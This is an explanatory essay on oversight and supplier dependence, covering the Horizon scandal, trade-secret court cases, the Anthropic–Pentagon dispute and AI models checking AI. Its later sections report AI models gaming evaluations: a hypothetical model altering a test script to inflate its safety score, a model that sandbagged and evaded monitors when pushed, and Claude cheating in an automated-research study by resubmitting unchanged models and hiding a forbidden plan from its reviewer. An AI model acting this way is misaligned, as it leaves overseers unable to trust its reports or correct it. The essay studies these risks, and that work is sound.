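This kind of access was expensive. The Post Office spent £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. The ruling itself overturned no convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

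The public inquiry published the first volume of its report, covering the harm and the compensation, in July 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* reported that Williams was still completing the other five volumes in July 2026, so the inquiry's findings about Fujitsu's responsibility are not yet complete.

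#### Still using Fujitsu

The Post Office still uses Horizon. It abandoned an attempt to build its own replacement because of the cost and complexity. It then extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2027 for £47 million, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. It planned to appoint another supplier by July 2026 to run Horizon while a new system is developed. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* reported that the Post Office had still not signed part of the deal.

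Fraser and the experts regarded the current version as much more reliable than its predecessors. Williams has since warned that this view may no longer be fully justified, given evidence from Fujitsu and the system's users.

Even the police forces investigating the Post Office scandal depend on Fujitsu, which runs the network they use to share information. The commander in charge of the investigation said such things "complicate matters", according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu police contract 'complicates' Post Office investigation*. Nobody has shown that Fujitsu interfered, but replacing a national police network in the middle of an investigation would be very difficult.

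### Trade secrets in court

In the Horizon litigation, the Post Office argued that it did not control the records. American suppliers of scoring and forensic software have argued instead that their methods are trade secrets.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the company behind the sentencing tool COMPAS refused to disclose how the tool weighed a defendant's characteristics or turned them into a risk score. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS rated him high risk, and argued that he could not challenge the score without seeing how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court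 had not understood the tool. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about it, and the majority had refused to let the company file a brief.

Checking the inputs may not help much if the weights are secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a wrong answer on his form, but without the weights he could not show how much it had affected his score.

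The secrecy went further in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017). The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS, the company that produced the scores, withheld its equations and source code from both the teachers and the district. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

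A federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. In his view, the remedy when a public body bases such decisions on a secret method that denies people a fair process is to strike down the policy, not to disclose the method. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

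In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, a program called TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to DNA mixtures from several people. Its maker, Cybergenetics, would let a defence expert see the source code only under strict conditions, including taking notes by hand and accepting heavy financial liability for a leak. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the company's founder estimated that reading them all would take eight and a half years. The appeal court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material and penalises them if they pass it on. It reasoned that the defence needed the code to properly test whether such new software was reliable enough to use as evidence, and that errors had already been found in similar programs.

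The courts reached different results partly because they were answering different questions. Loomis challenged one factor in a sentence that the judge said he would have imposed anyway. Pickett asked whether a jury should hear the evidence at all, and in Houston the score itself could end a teacher's career.

### Is secrecy justified?

Suppliers have good reasons to want secrecy. A company may spend years on a model, and once its method is public, rivals can copy it and it loses its protection as a trade secret. Attackers can also use published code to find a system's weaknesses. And people may game a system if they know its rules. If fraudsters learned that the benefits agency's model added 31 points for a second registered adult, they would register the second adult somewhere else.

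The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is much stronger for a fraud score than for DNA software, since a suspect cannot change his DNA. For COMPAS, the argument's strength varies from question to question, because a defendant can change his answers to an interviewer but not his criminal record.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that none of this justifies withholding evidence from a criminal defendant, because a protective order can address the concern. Civil courts regularly make companies show their source code to a competitor's experts under such orders, and a prisoner is much less likely than a competitor to steal the design. She also worries that a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases would encourage companies to claim more of their work as secret.

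This is a convincing answer to the refusal in *Loomis*, because an expert bound by the order can examine a model without giving it to competitors or teaching fraudsters how to beat it. But the terms of the order matter a great deal. Cybergenetics had also offered a confidential inspection, and an expert who may only take notes by hand can't do much with 170,000 lines of code. In Houston, the teachers' expert had more access to the code than any individual teacher would have had, and still could not reproduce the scores.

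A protective order can also prevent others from learning about a fault. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program discarded some data without alerting users, but a protective order barred him from discussing the code publicly. The medical examiner's office defended the program. Other defendants could not assess the dispute for themselves until ProPublica, a news organisation, persuaded the judge to lift the order in 2017. A court could avoid this by keeping the code sealed but letting the expert publish the findings. AI companies and outside evaluators now have similar disputes over what evaluators may publish.

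Protective orders also require a court, a lawyer and an available expert. The woman who lost her housing benefit may have none of these. For decisions like hers, the approach in Houston is more practical because it puts the burden on the agency. An agency that can't get enough information to let people contest a score shouldn't use that score to stop their payments.

### When the supplier disappears

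A court can order a supplier to disclose its records only while the supplier still exists. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", an AI chatbot for pupils and parents built by AllHere Education. By July the company had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. The district ended its dealings with AllHere, and federal prosecutors later charged the company's chief executive with defrauding investors.

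That summer Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineering manager, told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot had unnecessarily shared pupils' personal information with outside companies, against the district's rules. Someone with access to the system and its logs needed to check his claims, but most of the people who had run it were no longer at work.

One security specialist told IT Brew that customers should be able to switch to another AI supplier "in a matter of seconds". Switching would keep a service running, but a parent couldn't use the new chatbot to find out what the old one told her child in April, or who else received the conversation. Unless the district had kept its own copy of the logs, she would need AllHere's copy and somebody who could still read it.

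## Developers and users cut off from a deployed model

AllHere's customers lost their supplier when it collapsed. A supplier can also be solvent and willing to help but unable to reach its own model. In 2026 Anthropic told a court that it was in this position with Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. That June, after an order from the US government, it switched off two of its other models for every customer.

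### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a version called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two prohibitions.

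On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that might sabotage government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

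Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the technical case against the company in a four-page memo. He claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

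Anthropic replied on 22 April in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. It said that once Claude is running on a classified system, the company has no access to it, cannot see how people use it, and has "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic can influence the model only before the Pentagon puts it into operation.

Anthropic gave this account of its own product in a lawsuit it wanted to win, but the Pentagon could check it and had started auditing its Anthropic software for signs of tampering. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against the account and did not claim that the audit had found anything. In the Washington case, the government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).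 Outsiders can't inspect a classified network, so a concession by the party that runs it is probably the best evidence they will get.

### What isolation does to everyday oversight

When a business uses the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. On a classified network, a copy of the model runs on computers that Anthropic can't reach, so the Pentagon and its contractors are largely responsible for monitoring and maintaining it.

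The Pentagon holds whatever logs exist of its use of Claude. Claude Gov comes with a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. In the Horizon case, Fujitsu had the best records and the Post Office had to ask for them. The Pentagon is in a better position than the Post Office was, provided that somebody there reads the scores and can recognise a worrying pattern. This doesn't help an American who suspects that the Pentagon has used Claude to search her messages. Anthropic has no records to give her, so she would have to persuade a court, an inspector general or a member of Congress to get them from the Pentagon.

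A deployed Claude model is static and, unlike ordinary software, cannot be patched. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud contractors then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, compare its answers with those of people and earlier models, and decide whether to install it. Michael was therefore mistaken about drift, at least in the sense he described. A static model can still get worse at its job as the world changes, because its training did not cover weapons or alliances that appeared later.

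A model that stays the same helps investigators because they can put an old question to the version that first answered it. But if Anthropic fixes a fault for its commercial customers, the classified copy keeps the fault until the Pentagon accepts a new version. In the meantime, the Pentagon can change the model's instructions, keep it away from certain tasks or stop using it.

Misuse is harder to deal with because Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract term on these networks, and Anthropic would probably not find out if an officer broke it. The Pentagon and its contractors are best placed to notice, but the policy restricts their own conduct. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances would be a more credible check.

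Some information gets out informally. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Such conversations would be a poor substitute for a log if an AI supplier relied on them to track its model in wartime.

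Developers also depend on customers to report failures. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On a classified network, someone would first have to notice the fault and remove secret details from the report, and Anthropic's engineers would then have to reproduce the fault from what was left. A Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A reporting duty would achieve little on isolated networks unless the Pentagon also had to tell suppliers about failures.

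### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company brought two cases. Lin heard the California case, which concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She provisionally blocked the designation under that law in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

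In her view, once the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could get into the deployed model, the only factor specific to the company was that officials distrusted it, largely because it had criticised them in public. She ruled that they had unlawfully retaliated against its speech. The officials' behaviour did not suggest that they feared sabotage either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract.

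The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. It also asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once deployed, which is why Anthropic's filing was so detailed.

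In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. Otherwise, she thought,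 the government could designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked, even lawful terms enforced in good faith.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the laws are worded differently and neither court found that Anthropic could reach a model the Pentagon had already deployed. The D.C. majority reasonably focused on what happens before delivery, when the company that trains a model decides much of what it will refuse to do. Those refusals remain when the model is moved onto the classified network.

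Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates. This argument is less persuasive, because the Pentagon tests each new model and chooses whether to install it. Testing will catch a model that regularly refuses a common task, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because nobody can try every prompt. That is a reason to be careful with every supplier's models. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

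The National Law Review article warns that, under the majority's reading, ordinary commercial features could count as supply chain risks. A developer that can push updates could "manipulate" its product, and one that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay could "deny" the government access. Suppliers to the government may therefore want to show that they cannot access their deployed products, although this did not help Anthropic.

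Both rulings remain in force. Lin permanently blocked the first designation, but the second still applies, so defence contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

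### How the government cut off its own staff

Many federal employees lost access to Claude in February and March, although Anthropic had not switched anything off. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The General Services Administration, despite its one-dollar deal, suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform. On 2 March, three days after the president had ordered them to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is best done before adopting a system.

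The Pentagon gave itself longer. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline doesn't show how long replacement takes, but it suggests that officials did not think they could manage without Claude immediately. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic, which he had just called a security risk, to keep providing its services in the meantime. Anthropic argued that nobody would do this with a real saboteur.

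The D.C. majority accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break", because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This may have been a fair reason for a total ban, but it is worrying because an institution that would struggle to list where it uses a model will also struggle to check what the model is doing there.

### The June export directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export directive on two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic then disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, and they later returned to service.

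A rule about foreigners can shut out everyone because a supplier rarely knows the nationality of the people using its models. A company in Ohio may have one account and staff from 20 countries. If the supplier can't tell which of them the rule covers, switching the model off is the only sure way to comply. This would explain a complete shutdown, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

The ban on employees may matter more for oversight than the outage. An engineer barred from using a model because of her nationality cannot test it or diagnose its faults, even if she helped to build it and works for the company that owns it. It is unclear what happened to the barred employees' work, or to any foreign evaluators who were examining the models at the time. If one of them best understood a particular fault, her American colleagues would have had to learn about it from her notes.

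The Pentagon had already cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a risk in the dispute over Claude. Anthropic replied that many leading AI companies employ foreigners, so a similar directive aimed at a competitor could have much the same effect.

Customers outside the United States can also lose access to a model because of a US government decision. A British hospital that uses a model hosted by an American company has no contract with that government, and British voters have no say over it. In August 2026, a British review considered the risk of losing access to US models. A backup supplier would help the hospital only if the US decision did not also apply to that supplier, so a second American company might not be enough.

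### The dilemma, premise by premise

Anthropic could do nothing to its model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but in June it could take two models away from everyone at once. Together the cases suggest an argument that a customer cannot win:

1. A supplier that can reach a running model can repair it.
2. The same access allows the supplier to switch the model off or change how it behaves.
3. A supplier that cannot reach the model can do neither.
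4. The customer cannot repair the model itself.

If all four are true, the customer has to choose between a model that someone else can switch off and one that nobody can repair.

The first premise is mostly right, although access is useful only if the supplier knows something is wrong. The second is also right, but the June shutdown suggests it is too narrow. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government directive, so customers who trust their supplier completely still have to worry about anyone who can give it orders or break into its systems.

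The third premise is too strong. Cutting the connection removes the supplier's power over the copy in use, but the supplier has already shaped that copy through training, as the D.C. majority pointed out. It can also train a corrected version and choose whether to offer it to the customer.

A customer could retrain a deployed model to correct some faults if it holds the weights, employs machine-learning engineers and has a licence that permits changes. Few customers have all three, so most can only work around a fault, for example by having a person do the task that the model gets wrong.

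### Arrangements in between

The argument also assumes that a supplier has either full access or none. Several arrangements give it something in between.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier see faults? | Can it repair them? | Can it stop or change the model by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier hosts the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No contact after delivery | No | No | No |
| Cleared supplier staff on site | Yes, where the customer admits them | Yes, with permission | Not legitimately, but staff could misuse their access |
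| Read-only logs | Yes, many of them | No | No |
| Updates the customer tests and accepts | Only if the customer reports them | Yes, after a delay | No, unless the tests miss a hidden change |

Michael had listed cleared Anthropic engineers among the ways the company might affect its models after delivery. Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give these engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. But an officer can't tell a repair from sabotage without understanding what the engineer is typing, and an officer with that knowledge may not need the engineer. An engineer who discovers a fault during a classified operation also may not be free to describe it to the colleagues who are training the next model. And since US security clearances generally go to citizens, this arrangement would exclude many of the same people as the June directive.

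Read-only logs would let the supplier look for faults and misuse without being able to change anything. But a military analyst's prompts reveal what the military is interested in, so the Pentagon is unlikely to send them to a company. It could share the risk scores without the prompts, but Anthropic would then know that something was wrong and rarely what. Even sharing the scores might cause friction, because a supplier that dislikes what it sees can object or decline to renew the contract. The Pentagon had already held a single question from an executive against the company. A security-cleared inspector from outside the chain of command, with no supply contract to renew, could read the logs instead.

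The third arrangement comes closest to escaping the dilemma, and the Pentagon already had it. Changing the running model required both parties, because only Anthropic could make a new version of Claude and only the Pentagon could install it. Anthropic also suggested acceptance criteria, which are conditions a model must meet before the customer takes it, as an alternative to the ban.

Testing delays urgent repairs and can miss problems. The supplier may also stop offering new versions, or a government may forbid it from doing so. But a customer with its own copy can usually keep working while it looks for a replacement, which users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could not do with those models in June. The customer still depends on its supplier for the next version, which is a serious problem but a slower one than a model stopping overnight.

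### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

These arrangements determine who can change a model, but they leave open who should decide what it is used for. The government argues that a supplier should not make that decision. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control of the military belonged to the president and the Pentagon, not to "a tech company", as quoted in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The Justice Department also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude.

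Michael gave a more specific example in a sworn declaration, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. If this is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because no commander should have to call a company in the middle of an attack. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations and says it offered contract language that ruled out such a role.

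There is little dispute that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said so too, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Lin accepted that it could choose whichever supplier it liked. A company can decline to sell its product for a particular use without making military decisions.

Lawfare, a website about law and national security, has published a different criticism of relying on companies, which is that a supplier's refusal is no substitute for public law. The facts of this dispute support that criticism. Anthropic's restrictions bound only its own customers, and Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. After the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, OpenAI agreed to supply the military, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's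 claims about its control over AI technology*. Anthropic had also given up most of its restrictions in negotiations, and it had no reliable way to tell whether the Pentagon was following the remaining two. A statute would apply whichever company supplied the model, and courts and inspectors could enforce it even on a network that no supplier can see.

The argument works better for one restriction than the other. Amodei objected to surveillance partly because Congress had written the existing law before AI made it possible to analyse so much information about Americans. That is a reason to change the law, which a private company can't do by contract. His main claim about autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing people. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so it was well placed to judge this, and it would be strange to want a supplier that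 kept such doubts to itself. The Pentagon could run its own tests and disagree. But if it went ahead and the model killed the wrong people, officials would have to explain why they had ignored the company's warning, which would be on record.

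## When AI runs the tools that check AI

Anthropic had tested Claude, so it could question whether the model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But AI companies increasingly use their own models for such testing. A model may write the code for a safety test, review changes to that code, grade the answers, and monitor other models for misbehaviour. If a company could no longer do these jobs without its own model, it would depend on the system it was trying to check.

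In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. In August it reported that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In both cases Anthropic was reporting on its own product. The 80% figure covers all of the merged code, so it doesn't show how much of the testing and monitoring software Claude writes, or how closely engineers read that software before using it.

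### The model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and safety. It disclosed there that its staff, working under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

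Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals. Some of the checks behind that finding may have relied on software that the model had helped to debug, which makes the finding less reassuring. Other checks were more independent. The UK AI Security Institute and two private groups, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, tested the model, and Anthropic asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher, which none of them thought it could.

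METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it thought there might be undetected troubling behaviour.

A model can also corrupt its own evaluation by mistake. Suppose a test sends it 1,000 dangerous requests and counts how many it refuses, but the server times out on 60 of them. When asked to repair the script, the model changes it to count blank answers as refusals. The safety score rises by up to six percentage points although the model has not changed, and an engineer with a deadline has little reason to question the higher score.

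Measurement errors sometimes reach published results. After releasing the system card, Anthropic lowered several scores because better cheating-detection software had found cases that the original software missed. One score on a web-search test fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction was trivial, and Anthropic did not attribute the original error to Claude, but nobody knew about the error until someone improved the detector.

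The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who praised Anthropic for publishing so much but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and wanted outside evaluators with real authority. Anthropic's admission that the model had worked on its own tests supports his argument, because readers had no way to inspect the changes.

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 includes a section on why the company trusts its automated evaluation and monitoring tools. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the relevant capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its monitoring in August to most internal use of its most advanced agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. More monitoring is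 a sensible response, but if models also do the monitoring, the company becomes more dependent on them.

### How two checks can miss the same fault

A company that doubts one automated check can add another. How much this helps depends on whether both checks miss the same faults.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads new code before it goes into use, and an AI monitor then watches the code run. Each misses a fraction p of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p × p of them. If their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always miss the same faults, the fraction that gets past both is:

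p² + r·p(1 − p)

The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. When two checks have the same miss rate p, r is the amount by which the share of faults that both miss exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p), the variance of either check's misses. If each check misses 10% of faults, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the reviewer's misses that the monitor catches |
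|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

In every row of the table, a company that tested the reviewer and the monitor separately would find that each caught 90% of faults. To measure the correlation between their misses, it would have to run both on the same faults and count how often both missed the same one.

A less accurate checker can therefore catch more of the faults that the AI reviewer misses. If r is 0.5, adding the AI monitor leaves 55 faults in 1,000 undetected. Adding a human who misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI reviewer's, would leave only 30. This is a good reason to keep people involved even after a model becomes more accurate than they are, as long as they don't simply defer to it.

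These correlation values are hypothetical. Using one model as both reviewer and monitor would probably raise r, as would using two models that learned from much the same data. Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same flawed information, such as an incomplete log or a misleading code comment. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium site, argues that an AI agent and its monitor are often the same model with different instructions, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in the other. That is plausible, but the post offers no data on how often they fail together. Switching to another company's model should reduce the correlation, though not necessarily to zero.

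False reassurance can also make checkers miss faults. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts after being told how often the drafter made mistakes. The true rate was 30%. When reviewers were told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers could find the errors, since they corrected a wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. If a company gives two checkers the same falsely low error rate, both may stop looking things up.

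The formula also assumes that faults are accidental. If a model were deliberately hiding its misbehaviour, the faults would be concentrated where its checkers are weakest, so miss rates measured on ordinary faults would be too low.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading it for signs of misbehaviour. There is usually too much text for people to read, so another model does most of the reading.

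Reading an agent's chain of thought can reveal things that its actions alone do not. If an agent deletes a file, its chain of thought may show that it took the file for a duplicate, or that it was removing evidence of a failed test. But this only works if the text reflects the computation that led to the action, and nothing guarantees that it does. In a 2025 paper, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

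OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

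OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show Astra's abilities rather than its usual behaviour. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

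The drop in flags is hard to interpret on its own, because a monitor raises fewer flags both when a model behaves better and when it hides its misbehaviour better. OpenAI reports improvements in other alignment tests, which makes it more likely that the model is behaving better. It also monitors its agents' full records, including their actions, and not only the chain of thought. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol, because Astra's reasoning is less informative.

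Adding more monitors may not help much if they all rely on the same uninformative chain of thought, because even monitors from different companies would then fail together. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

A developer's design choices can also determine how much reasoning there is to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it produces any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. There is a good case for such a standard, because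 without it a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

### Why people can't do all the checking

The usual defence of automated oversight is that models now produce far more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting). The company reached the target after ten months.

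By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

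These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On that scale, about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as the 11 or so in early 2025. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before but still falling behind.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence for the automated reviewers, but the measures are crude and miss outages, unnoticed faults, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, so results may differ at other firms.

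### Letting models repair models

Besides keeping up with published research, AI can run its own experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of correcting bad behaviour in other models. They chose ten problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and studied the scores before proposing another.

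The best methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test that Claude had never seen, and they also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. It cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

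Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The approach also needs a score for Claude to improve, so it does not work for types of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

Claude also cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

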